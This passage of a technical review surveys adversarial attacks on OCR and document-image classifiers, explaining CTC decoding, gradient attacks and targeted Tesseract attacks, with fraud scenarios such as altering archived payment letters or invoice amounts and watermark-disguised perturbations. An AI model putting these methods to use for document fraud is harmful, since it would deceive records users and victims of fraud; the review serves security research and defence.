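# Adversarial attacks on OCR and document-image classifiers in digitisation

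## How scanned records are read and filed, and what an adversarial example is

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns the image of a page into text that a computer can store and search. Banks, archives and public offices use it to digitise paper records, often with a second program, a document-image classifier, which assigns each scanned page to a type such as letter, invoice or form. Both programs now mostly use neural networks. Someone who slightly alters an image in the right places can make a neural network give a wrong answer, while a person looking at the same image notices nothing or dismisses the change as a blemish. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

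Most of the research concerns photographs of objects, and much less of it concerns documents. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) judge in *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* that attacks on text recognition have been studied far too little by comparison.

### The path of one letter

A supplier might send a town council a one-page letter that reads, "We have not received your payment of 1,400 euros." The council's post room scans it. The scanner measures the brightness of the page at several million points and stores each measurement as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Software straightens the image if the page went in crooked. Many systems also binarise the image, turning every pixel below a chosen brightness threshold black and every other pixel white.

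Binarisation can erase small changes to a document image that would survive in a photograph. If an attacker darkens a patch of paper from 250 to 245 and the threshold is 128, the patch still comes out white. Guo and colleagues note that researchers designed most attacks for colour or grey images, which have a wide range of pixel values, and that these attacks do poorly on images with only two values.

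In layout analysis, the next step, the software finds the blocks of text on the page and cuts them into one-line strips. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes a workflow in which the software then scales and normalises each strip to resemble the recogniser's training images, runs the recogniser on it, and joins the results into the text of the page. A classifier files the letter under its type. The text may then go into a search index, a translation system or a payments database, and the people who use those may never look at the scan again.

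### How a machine reads a line

Older OCR programs cut each line of text into images of single letters, measure features such as closed loops, line directions and crossings, and give the measurements to a simple classifier that picks the most likely letter. The cutting is the weak point because touching or broken letters give the classifier bad images, and Song and Shmatikov report that its performance then drops severely.

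A line recogniser takes the image of a whole line and outputs a string of characters, without first cutting the line into separate characters. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, has worked this way since it replaced its older character-based model. Its network moves along the line and produces a list of 111 probabilities, covering the possible English characters, for every three pixel columns. A line image 1,200 pixels wide, with perhaps 80 letters, therefore gives 400 lists.

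Tesseract and many similar systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to turn the 400 lists into 80 letters. CTC adds a "blank" symbol to the alphabet, meaning "no new letter here". The network assigns probabilities to all the symbols at each position, and the decoder then collapses the sequence by merging repeats and then dropping the blanks, a rule Hannun (2017) illustrates in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*. The sequence c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". The blank also makes double letters possible, since the two t's in "letter" would merge without a blank between them. Trained CTC models output the blank at most positions, a tendency that the method in *Variational Connectionist Temporal Classification* aims to correct.

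Many different sequences collapse to the same string. CTC calls each of them an alignment, and the probability of a string *t* given an image *x* is the sum over all of them:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} \prod_{i=1}^{M} (y^i)_{a^i}$$

Here *A* is the set of alignments of length *M* that collapse to *t*, and $(y^i)_{a^i}$ is the network's probability for the symbol that alignment *a* has at position *i*. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

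Adding up the probabilities of alignments that give the same string can change which output the system chooses. Suppose there are only two positions, and at each the network gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" 0.4. A greedy decoder takes the likeliest symbol at each position, gets two blanks, and outputs nothing. But that alignment has a probability of 0.36, while the three alignments that collapse to "a" add up to 0.64. Beam search, which Tesseract uses, keeps several promising alignments and adds up those that give the same string, so it can find the "a". Raising the probability of one letter at one position may therefore not be enough for an attacker who wants the decoder to output a particular word.

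Some line recognisers use attention instead of CTC, weighting different parts of the image as the network outputs one character at a time. Guo and colleagues describe these recognisers as less prone to noise from irrelevant regions but slower, because the network must produce each character before it can start the next.

The newest type is the vision-language reader, a generative model that takes a page image, usually with an instruction, and writes out the text or answers questions about it. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its encoder divides a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 "vision tokens", the units the rest of the model processes. A language model with about 3 billion parameters, of which about 570 million are active at a time, then generates text from those tokens and the instruction.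 Models of this kind replace the separate programs for finding and recognising text, and they have no column-by-column alignment with the page. Wei and colleagues report about 97% precision when the text has fewer than ten times as many tokens as the image, and about 60% at twenty times, so the model transcribes less faithfully when the encoder compresses the page more.

### How a machine files a page

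Document-image classifiers differ mainly in what they take as input. The lightest use only the image. Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, reduce each page to 240 by 240 pixels before classifying it, which makes ten-point type about three pixels high. A network can hardly read words at that size, so it has to rely on visual features such as where the blocks of text sit, whether there is a letterhead and how much of the page is white.

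Other systems classify only the text that OCR produces, so an attacker who alters the scan can mislead them only by causing OCR errors. Models such as LayoutLMv2 and DocFormer combine the image, the words and the positions of the words on the page. In the comparison that Fronteau and colleagues cite, these models score best on RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark of scanned pages. However, they need OCR first and run more slowly than image-only networks. Fronteau's team, at the French bank Crédit Agricole, expects firms to prefer the lighter image-only networks unless they really need the extra accuracy.

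### What counts as an attack

In this report, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. This excludes accidental damage and changes that also make a person misread the input.

The word "deliberately" excludes ordinary mistakes, such as when a recogniser outputs "rn" for "m" on a clean page or a classifier mislabels a kind of form absent from its training data. It also excludes accidental damage such as coffee stains, folds, fading and a dirty scanner glass. Such damage can ruin recognition, but nobody has chosen where it falls, and that choice greatly affects how often models fail. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes, citing earlier work, that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when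 the noise is much larger. An experiment that claims to show an attack should therefore compare it with random changes of the same size. Without that comparison, the results may show only that the model performs poorly on degraded pages.

The second half of the definition excludes ordinary forgery. If someone retouches the supplier's letter so that it visibly demands 7,400 euros, the clerk and the computer both correctly read 7,400. In an adversarial example, the clerk still reads 1,400. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction for sound. They do not count hidden voice commands as adversarial examples, strictly speaking, because the altered recording no longer resembles the original input.

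The distinction between adversarial examples and forgeries is a little unclear for documents, though. A reader may well notice a pale watermark or uneven ink and dismiss it as part of the paper. If the words stay legible and the mark makes the model fail, the page is still an adversarial example, even though the alteration is visible.

No one can identify an attack from the output alone, because a misread sentence such as "We have now received your payment" looks the same in the database whether a smudge or a deliberate alteration caused it.

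### Who could do it, and why

The sender has the best opportunity for an attack because the sender makes the page. Someone who submits a file by e-mail or through a web form controls every pixel of it, while someone who posts a letter controls only what survives the printer and the council's scanner. Song and Shmatikov name invoices and contracts as documents where a changed date, number or address would do serious harm. An attacker could gain, for example, if a manager approves the amount on the page and the accounts system enters a different one. Guo and colleagues report that researchers have also designed an attack that makes a cheque-processing system register the wrong deposit amount.

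Fronteau and colleagues describe large companies that sort incoming customer documents, such as identity cards, invoices and tax notices, by machine. An applicant for a loan or a benefit might want a page to pass as the type of document the procedure requires, or to be sorted into a group that gets less scrutiny.

Insiders or intruders may also be able to alter the stored images between scanning and recognition. An employee who had diverted the supplier's 1,400 euros would benefit if the archive held "now received" in place of "not received", and would benefit more if a search for the supplier's name did not return the letter. The employee could delete the file, but an altered image leaves the record in place and looks right to anyone who opens it.

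The attacks described here all take place after training and do not change the model. People who supply training documents could also use them to corrupt the model, but that is data poisoning, a separate subject.

### Aims, access and budget

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they occur in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Readers can conclude little from an experiment unless they know all of these.

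An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, such as gibberish in place of the letter's text. A targeted attack, which is generally harder, aims for one particular output, such as "now" in place of "not".

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. White-box access is realistic for Tesseract, whose trained parameters are public. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may include probabilities or may be just the final text or label. Such an attacker can query the system repeatedly, or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the real one.

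The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed in the experiment. Carlini and Wagner describe the three common ways to measure the difference between two images. L0 counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit on it still lets the attacker change every pixel.

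Papers often put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to judge the size of a budget. An L∞ budget of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels out of 255 (0.02 × 255). Fronteau and colleagues test budgets from 0.005 to 0.20, or about 1 to 51 grey levels. Kurakin and colleagues limit most of their work on photographs to 16 levels, because people see changes up to that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The tolerable limit for documents is probably lower, because a white page has no texture to mask noise.

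L2 budgets are harder to picture because the same budget allows changes that look very different on the page. An image of 240 by 240 pixels with three colour channels has 172,800 values. An L2 budget of 2 allows the attacker to shift every value by about 1.2 grey levels, or to change four values from black to white and leave the rest untouched. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

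Bit depth also limits how small a change to an image can be. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an ordinary 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. An attack computed in fractions of a grey level must still work after rounding when the file is saved.

### Three ways to compute the change

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced. Write *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer, θ for the model's parameters and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Then the altered image is

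$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method computes whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the loss, then in a single step changes every pixel by the full budget in that direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired answer and subtracts the term to lower the loss for that answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of so crude a step to the roughly linear way in which neural networks respond to small changes. A purely linear model might multiply each of 57,600 pixels (240 by 240) by a weight of size 0.01 and add up the results. If each pixel can change by at most 0.02, one pixel can shift the total by only 0.0002. If every pixel changes by the full amount in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 11.5. If the pixels move up and down at random by the same amount,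 the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.05. The two patterns look equally faint, but the first has about 240 times the effect. For the same reason, stains and scanner noise are a poor stand-in for an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Recognising these digits is similar to character-by-character OCR. With ε at 0.25, or 64 grey levels, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. This is a large change, but they argue that it is fair here because each pixel in these images records little more than whether there is ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

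One big step can overshoot, because the gradient is only accurate near the image at which one computes it. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\big\}$$

In their experiments, the step size α was one grey level, and clipping returned any pixel more than ε from its original value to that limit. At a budget of 16 levels they ran 20 steps. On photographs, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at small and moderate budgets, and it distorted the picture less.

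Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure in a more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\big)$$

where *S* is whatever set of changes the experiment permits and Π returns the image to the nearest permitted point after each step. With an L∞ budget this is just clipping again. In their experiments they started the procedure from random points within the budget, for some images 100,000 times over, and the final losses came out tightly clustered. From this they conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. It is a conjecture from two small image sets, neither of them scanned pages.

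Carlini and Wagner turn the problem around. Their attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong answer *t*:

$$\min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term is the size of the change, measured in a chosen norm. The function *f* is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs *t*. In the version Carlini and Wagner chose, it measures how far the score of *t* falls below the best competing score. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms, and the program finds a suitable value by repeated trial. The final condition keeps every pixel's brightness valid. Because the changes can be tiny, Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole grey levels before counting a success, and repair the attack if rounding has broken it. In one case they changed a photograph's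 classification by altering only the last bit of each pixel, a single grey level. Song and Shmatikov adapted this formulation to Tesseract by replacing *f* with the CTC loss of a chosen string.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of OCR error is the character error rate (CER), which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. It can exceed 1. If the true text is "Paid" and the system outputs "Paid in full", the eight extra characters divided by the true length of four give a CER of 2.

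Character error rate (CER) is a good measure of untargeted attacks, which are more successful the more errors they cause, but it barely registers targeted ones. If the supplier's letter has 2,000 characters, reading "not" as "now" is one substitution and gives a CER of 0.0005, lower than that of many unaltered scans.

The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. For untargeted attacks, Fronteau and colleagues include only pages that the classifier gets right before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. Suppose a classifier files 900 of 1,000 clean pages correctly and an attack makes it misfile 450 of those. The success rate is 50%, and accuracy under attack is 45% if the other 100 stay wrong. Papers may report either figure.

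The criterion for success is stricter for a targeted attack on a line recogniser, because the output must match the chosen string in length and in every character. An attack that turns the line into gibberish still fails, even though the character error rate (CER) is very high.

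## Making a line recogniser output a chosen word

The employee who diverted the supplier's 1,400 euros needs the stored text to contain "now" instead of "not", with every other character on the line unchanged. In 2018, Song and Shmatikov published what they believed to be the first adversarial examples against a model that turns an image into a sequence of characters. Their attack lets the attacker choose the output words. They tested it on an alpha release of Tesseract 4 with clean, computer-rendered text, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well it would work on a scanned page today. The method is less outdated, because many line recognisers still use CTC.

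The attack assumes the attacker knows the whole workflow, including the preprocessing, the network's parameters and the decoder. Song and Shmatikov loaded Tesseract's published parameters into their own copy of the network, used it to compute the altered images, and then ran Tesseract itself on them. Their figures therefore include the effect of Tesseract's own scaling and beam search, which a test on the copy alone could have missed.

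### The objective

For the council's letter, the target string *t′* is the whole line as the employee wants it to come out: "We have now received your payment of 1,400 euros." The attack looks for the image *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'} \ c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'), t') + \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x' \in [x_{\min}, x_{\max}]^p$$

Here *x* is the clean image of the line, *f*(*x′*) is the network's lists of probabilities for the altered image, and *p* is the number of pixels. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, *c* balances reaching the target, measured here by the CTC loss, against keeping the alteration small. Tesseract's valid brightness values range from −1 to 1.

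The program uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the pixel values slightly at each step to lower the total. For single words, Song and Shmatikov used 1,000 steps with *c* set to 20.

A step can push a pixel outside the valid range. Clipping it back would work, but Song and Shmatikov borrow a substitution from Carlini and Wagner that makes clipping unnecessary. They give each pixel a new variable ω, which can be any number at all, and compute the brightness from it:

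$$x' = \alpha \tanh(\omega) + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{x_{\max} + x_{\min}}{2}$$

The function tanh squeezes every number into the interval from −1 to 1, so *x′* always lies between the two limits. For Tesseract α is 1 and β is 0, and the formula reduces to *x′* = tanh(ω). The optimiser can then move ω freely. (Song and Shmatikov print the formula with a further division by 2. That would confine Tesseract's pixels to between −0.5 and 0.5, half the valid range, so it is presumably a slip.)

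The CTC loss also differs from the function that Carlini and Wagner chose, which reaches zero as soon as the model gives the wanted answer. The CTC loss reaches zero only when the target string has a probability of 1, so the search keeps accepting larger alterations in exchange for extra confidence after the decoder already outputs the target. Song and Shmatikov also fixed *c* in advance instead of looking for the smallest value that worked. Smaller alterations than those they report might therefore have been enough for some words.

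### A worked example

Suppose a line is only two positions long, and at each position the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to "a", 0.5 to "b" and 0.2 to the blank. Three alignments collapse to "b": b followed by b (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), b followed by a blank (0.10), and a blank followed by b (0.10). Their probabilities add up to 0.45. The same sum for "a" is 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.21, so the decoder outputs "b".

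An attacker who wants "a" has to change the image so that the probabilities shift. If the change swaps the values for "a" and "b" at both positions, the probabilities of the two strings also swap and the decoder outputs "a". If it swaps them at only the first position, the two strings are equally probable.

| String | Clean image | First position swapped | Both positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
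| "b" | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| "a" | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| "ab" | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "ba" | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| (nothing) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Producing a chosen output is harder than causing an error. In the middle column, a greedy decoder would output "ab", which is enough for an attacker who wants any error but not for one who wants "a". The loss for the target "a" tracks progress better than the output does. It falls from 1.56 on the clean image to 1.17 after the first swap and 0.80 after the second, so gradient descent can follow it before the output is correct.

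The attacker needs less than a full swap. With the blank's probability at 0.2, "a" becomes more likely than "b" once its probability at both positions passes 0.4. The attacker also doesn't have to choose which position carries the letter, because the CTC loss sums over all the alignments that give the target.

### Why a line is harder to hit than a label

To make a classifier file a letter as an invoice, an attacker has to raise the invoice score above the others. A targeted attack on a line recogniser has to change one of the 49 characters in the line from the supplier's letter, counting spaces and the full stop, and preserve the other 48. Using the loss on the whole string helps, because that loss rises if the alteration damages "received" while turning "not" into "now".

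The target may also differ in length from the original. Turning "ascend" into "descend" means replacing one letter with two. CTC allows this because Tesseract produces about five lists of probabilities per letter in the earlier example of an 80-letter line, and blank is normally the most likely output in most of them. Song and Shmatikov identify the size of the alphabet as a further difficulty. Tesseract recognises about 110 characters, made up of capitals, lower-case letters, digits and symbols, while the speech recognisers that other researchers were attacking at the time used 26 letters.

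Context is the main difficulty. Tesseract's network begins with a small convolutional layer, which responds to local shapes, and then shrinks the image threefold in each direction. Next, four LSTM (long short-term memory) layers carry information from each position to the next. The first runs vertically through each column. The other three run along the line, one of them in reverse, so the probabilities at any position depend on the whole line, including the part after it.

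As a result, the same alteration can have different effects in different words. Song and Shmatikov give the example of an altered "in" that makes Tesseract output "exclude" for "include". Copying those altered pixels onto "internally" may not produce "externally", because the different letters that follow change the network's internal values. An attacker also can't paste a whole altered word from one document into another. Forgers therefore have to run the computation again for every line, after the wording and layout are final.

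### Opposites in sixteen fonts

For their main test Song and Shmatikov took 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, keeping only pairs that look alike. The two words could differ by at most two character edits if the original had five letters or fewer, three if it had six to nine, and four if it was longer. They rendered each word in 16 fonts and asked for its opposite. The percentages of words for which Tesseract output exactly the opposite were:

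| Typeface | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Courier | 79.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Georgia | 91.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Times New Roman | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

The attack succeeded on about 93% of the 1,920 images. Tesseract read 97% to 100% of the clean images correctly, so ordinary misreadings explain almost none of these successes. It read "hire" as "fire", "glad" as "sad", "overtly" as "covertly" and "appreciation" as "depreciation". The attack did worst on regular Courier, with 25 failures out of 120, and the paper offers no explanation. Tesseract sometimes returns no text for an image that is too noisy, but this happened to at most one word per font. In nearly all the failures, it returned either the original word or another word that was not the target.

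The average L2 distance was between 2.7 and 3.4, depending on the font. If Song and Shmatikov measured it on Tesseract's scale from −1 to 1, a distance of 3 would be enough to change 225 pixels by about 25 grey levels each, or to turn two pixels from black to white. In the published examples, the changes appear as a faint speckle on and around the letters, and the words remain easy to read.

The attack was not compared with random noise of the same size. This matters less for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, since noise would hardly ever turn "hire" into exactly "fire". Tesseract is sensitive to small changes, though. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports that flipping one well-chosen pixel made Tesseract read about half of the tested word images as another English word, although not one the attacker had chosen in advance.

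The test was easier than the employee's task in two ways. Each image held a single word, so the attack did not have to preserve the rest of a line, and every target word already looked like the original. Song and Shmatikov write that their targets have to be somewhat similar in appearance, whereas attacks on speech recognisers could aim at any sentence.

### Altered emails

Attacking a whole page takes little more work than attacking a single line. The attacker renders the page, picks the words to change, computes an altered image for each line that contains one, and puts the altered lines back into the page. This works because the network processes each line separately, so it still transcribes the unaltered lines correctly.

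Choosing the replacement words takes more care than placing them. Song and Shmatikov note that replacing "fired" with "hired" in "They carelessly fired the barn" leaves the sentence grammatical but makes it nonsense. They suggest using a language model to discard substitutions that make a sentence improbable. A changed date must also match any weekday given with it.

They demonstrated the attack on two emails from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence, which they re-rendered as clean images. The first is an invitation to a dinner on Tuesday, May 19, which Tesseract reads as Thursday, May 21. The new day and date match, and they fall within the visit the writer announces earlier in the message. A request to stop by for 5 minutes becomes a request for 50, and the signature changes from Terry to Jerry. Spelling and grammar checks would not flag any of these changes.

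The second email welcomes President Obama's decision to increase the number of US forces in Afghanistan. In the output, the decision is to decrease them, and the later phrase about the US increasing its commitment changes in the same way, while the allies' "substantial increase" is unchanged. (The paper's figure shows "increase" becoming "decrease", but Song and Shmatikov's discussion of it reverses the two words.) The altered version is a bit odd because it praises a cut in troops as proof of resolve and then mentions new force contributions. An attentive reader might notice this, but a search index would include the altered text anyway.

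These are two successful examples, and the paper gives no success rate for whole emails. Opportunities are common, though, because 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection (28%) contain words from the short list of antonyms. An attacker who also wanted to change figures and names would have many more.

### Misfiling through the text

If a workflow files documents by their OCR text, the sender can redirect a document by changing the words the classifier receives. The text doesn't have to make sense if nobody reads it.

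Song and Shmatikov use a greedy procedure to choose the words. For each word in the document, the program lists the words in the classifier's vocabulary that are within a small number of character edits. It tries each candidate in the document and records how far the classifier's score for the correct class falls. It keeps the most damaging replacement for each word, then makes these replacements one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The altered text becomes the target string for the image attack. Choosing the words requires only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. To aim for a particular wrong class, the program picks the replacements that raise that class's score the most.

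They first tried it on sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a film review is favourable. One classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the other was a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews. The first was right on 78.4% of unaltered test reviews and the second on 90.1%. With at most two edits per word, the procedure had to replace about 30% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes review to push the score for the correct answer below 0.1. For IMDB, replacing 1% to 2% of the words pushed the score below 0.01.

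Song and Shmatikov then made images of 250 of these reviews from each source. Tesseract produced the intended text with 92% accuracy for Rotten Tomatoes and 88.7% for IMDB. The accuracy of the sentiment classifiers on Tesseract's output fell from 100% to 5% for Rotten Tomatoes and to 0% for IMDB. In one favourable review, "fun" came out as "junk" and "best" as "mess", and the score for a positive opinion dropped from 0.91 to 0.07. The altered text is barely English, but this doesn't affect the classifier because it only counts words.

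The fall from 100% was measured only on 250 reviews that the classifier had got right and that the word replacements had already been shown to defeat. The figures therefore show that successful text attacks survive being turned into an image and read by Tesseract very well, but they don't measure what share of all the reviews an attacker might try would be misclassified.

A third experiment is closer to document filing. It used messages from internet newsgroups on atheism, religion, graphics and space. The classifier was again a logistic regression on word counts, with 84.7% accuracy on unaltered messages. For every pair of topics, word replacements alone could move at least 97.5% of the messages to the attacker's chosen topic. The share of words that had to change varied widely, with about 6% needed to move a message from graphics to religion and about 34% from religion to space. Song and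 Shmatikov made images of 250 successful cases, and the classifier put 86.3% of the resulting texts in the attacker's chosen topic.

These classifiers were simple even for 2018. An experiment with a different purpose suggests that present-day language models cope better with garbled text. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, distorted nine university assignments with stripes, uneven ink and altered spacing to stop students from feeding them to a chatbot through OCR. The OCR program EasyOCR read the distorted assignments with a character error rate (CER) of 56%. ChatGPT still scored 78% on the assignments when working from that text, against 94% from the clean version. A model that can handle so many errors would probably also not be misled by "a whole lot of junk" in an otherwise glowing review. It would have far fewer clues that "We have now received your payment" was wrong, because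 that sentence has no visible errors.

### Words in photographs

Two years later Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, extended the attack to recognisers that use attention instead of CTC. Three of their five recognisers (CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net) use CTC, and two (RARE and TRBA) use attention. They worked on scene text, such as signs and shopfronts in photographs, with each image cropped to a single word. The results therefore show more about how the two kinds of recogniser respond than about how the attack would work on a full page.

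In an attention recogniser, the probability of each character depends on the image and on the characters before it. There are no alignments to add up, and the loss for a target string is

$$L_{\text{att}}(x', t') = -\sum_{i} \log p(t'_i \mid x', t'_1, \dots, t'_{i-1})$$

An attacker can minimise this in the same way as the CTC loss. Xu and colleagues simplify it by keeping only the terms for the characters they want to change and treating the rest as constant. However, any change to the image can affect the other terms, and leaving them out removes the penalty for damaging other letters in the word. That may be tolerable for a six-letter word but would be riskier for a line of 80 letters.

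Xu and colleagues capped the alteration at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 25 grey levels, and aimed at strings that differed from the true word in two characters. On seven sets of photographs and two of synthetic images, the reported success rate was above 99% for every recogniser, including those that use attention. The attention model TRBA usually needed the most steps, about 34 to 52, but RARE, which also uses attention, needed about as few as the CTC model CRNN, at 14 to 27. These counts can't be compared fairly with the 1,000 steps used by Song and Shmatikov, who fixed the number in advance, because Xu and colleagues stopped as soon as an attack succeeded.

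However, it is not entirely clear what they counted as success. They describe running each attack until the edit distance "is not 0", which sounds like a test for any wrong output rather than a chosen one. Some published examples do hit a specific target, such as "cop" read as "cvpr", the initials of the conference where the paper appeared. But if the looser test also applied to the targeted runs, a success rate above 99% overstates how often the attacker got the exact word.

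The same doubt affects their trial on Baidu OCR, a commercial service whose parameters they did not have. They made adversarial versions of 800 images using CRNN and TRBA and submitted them. They report success rates of 26.7% and 25.1% for the targeted images and 22.3% and 20.9% for the untargeted ones. A targeted attack should succeed less often than an untargeted one, especially on a model it was not built for. The opposite result would make sense if any changed reading counted as a success, because the targeted images carry larger alterations. The paper's "targeted" examples fit that explanation, since they include "wrappers" read as "wrapper" and "graphic" as "9raphic", which look like ordinary OCR errors.

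Xu and colleagues also give no error rate for Baidu on the unaltered photographs. Their own five recognisers misread 6% to 36% of the clean images, depending on the model and the set, so a commercial service might well get some of the 800 wrong without any attack. One of the untargeted examples, "logistic" read as "ogistIC", differs partly in capital letters, and they acknowledge that Baidu's alphabet may not match that of their models. The trial is evidence that altered images can cause errors in a commercial service, but it is not good evidence that an attacker can choose the output.

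Among the five recognisers, images made for one fooled another in 6% to 33% of cases. Those made with CRNN, which has a much simpler design than TRBA, fooled the other recognisers most often. Song and Shmatikov's images had not worked on any of the other OCR programs they discuss.

### Newer recognisers

The line recognisers researchers now develop differ from Tesseract 4 mainly in how they process the image. *FlexReader* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that CTC decoding has stayed the same from CRNN through to the more recent SVTR and SVTRv2, while designers concentrated on extracting better visual features. An attacker with the parameters of one of these models could therefore compute the same objective. The search's success rate and the size of the alteration it needs would depend on the new layers, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the antonym test on them.

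Security research has been slow to move on to these models. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on the same five recognisers that Xu and colleagues had attacked, which date from 2016 to 2019. Without the defence, a targeted attack disguised as a watermark succeeded on 98.9% to 100% of the images. This confirms that the older models are vulnerable to a second method, but does not show whether newer models are vulnerable too.

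Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Attack*, tested recent scene-text models. They object that earlier attacks cause only a few character errors, which a dictionary or language model could easily correct. Their method attacks every character in the image so that too little of the original word remains to reconstruct it. The objection is fair for outputs such as "9raphic", but it is weaker for a chosen word, because "fire" and "now" are dictionary words and a language model would need evidence from the surrounding text to prefer "hire" or "not".

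Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen output, generally do worse on newer designs. Beerens and Higham found in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* that TrOCR, a transformer-based recogniser, was less vulnerable to targeted attacks than to untargeted ones.

Attackers who see only the output text have achieved less still. In a separate part of their work on homework, Salaun and colleagues attacked single lines by querying Tesseract, often thousands of times. Changes of up to 16 grey levels made little difference. At 64 levels, the stronger of their two working methods raised the character error rate (CER) on the attacked lines to about 49%, but they were trying only to spoil the text, not to produce particular words. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried to make the vision-language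 reader DeepSeek-OCR produce chosen text using only its output, but did not succeed.

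## Perturbations hidden in watermarks, ink and black-and-white pixels

Song and Shmatikov measured the size of their alterations by L2 distance. A clerk in the council's post room would judge the letter by eye, and a mark she couldn't explain could make her suspicious. Later researchers therefore tried to disguise the alterations as things people expect on a document, such as a watermark or an uneven pen stroke, but few tested whether the disguise works on readers.

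### Why documents are harder to alter than photographs

A letter is mostly blank paper, so it lacks the texture that hides small changes in a photograph. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) ran an ordinary attack on images of single words, limiting the size of the change in two ways. With an L2 limit, the typical change in Georgia type was about 5 grey levels per pixel. With an L∞ limit, the attack finished in 11 steps instead of 43, but the typical change was about 13 levels and the noise covered the background.

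An attacker can also alter a photograph by adding a small, conspicuous patch in one corner and leaving the rest unchanged. A dense page of text has no free corner, and a patch over the text would hide the words. Keeping the change small is also harder because the recogniser relies on context, so changing one letter usually means altering its neighbours as well.

Each pixel in a black-and-white scan is either black or white, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. A single black pixel added to a white margin is a visible speck, even though the L0 distance from the original image is only 1.

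Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a reader notices on a page. A reader may notice one stray speck but will not question the word "COPY" in pale grey across the whole sheet, even though it changes far more pixels.

### A watermark over the target word

Chen and colleagues hide the alteration in a watermark because readers are so used to watermarks that they ignore them. The attack is white-box and targeted, and it uses the CTC loss of the chosen string, as Song and Shmatikov's does.

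To turn "not" into "now" in the supplier's letter, the program would first run an ordinary attack, without a watermark, and mark every pixel the attack changes. It would then remove isolated specks and keep the largest remaining area, which in Chen and colleagues' tests lay over the text they wanted to change. Finally, it would place a pale grey watermark large enough to cover that area. It could colour only the background so that the letters stay black.

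The next step confines the attack to the watermark. The program builds a mask Ω, which is 1 for every pixel inside the watermark and 0 elsewhere, and starts from the watermarked image *x*₀. It then repeats

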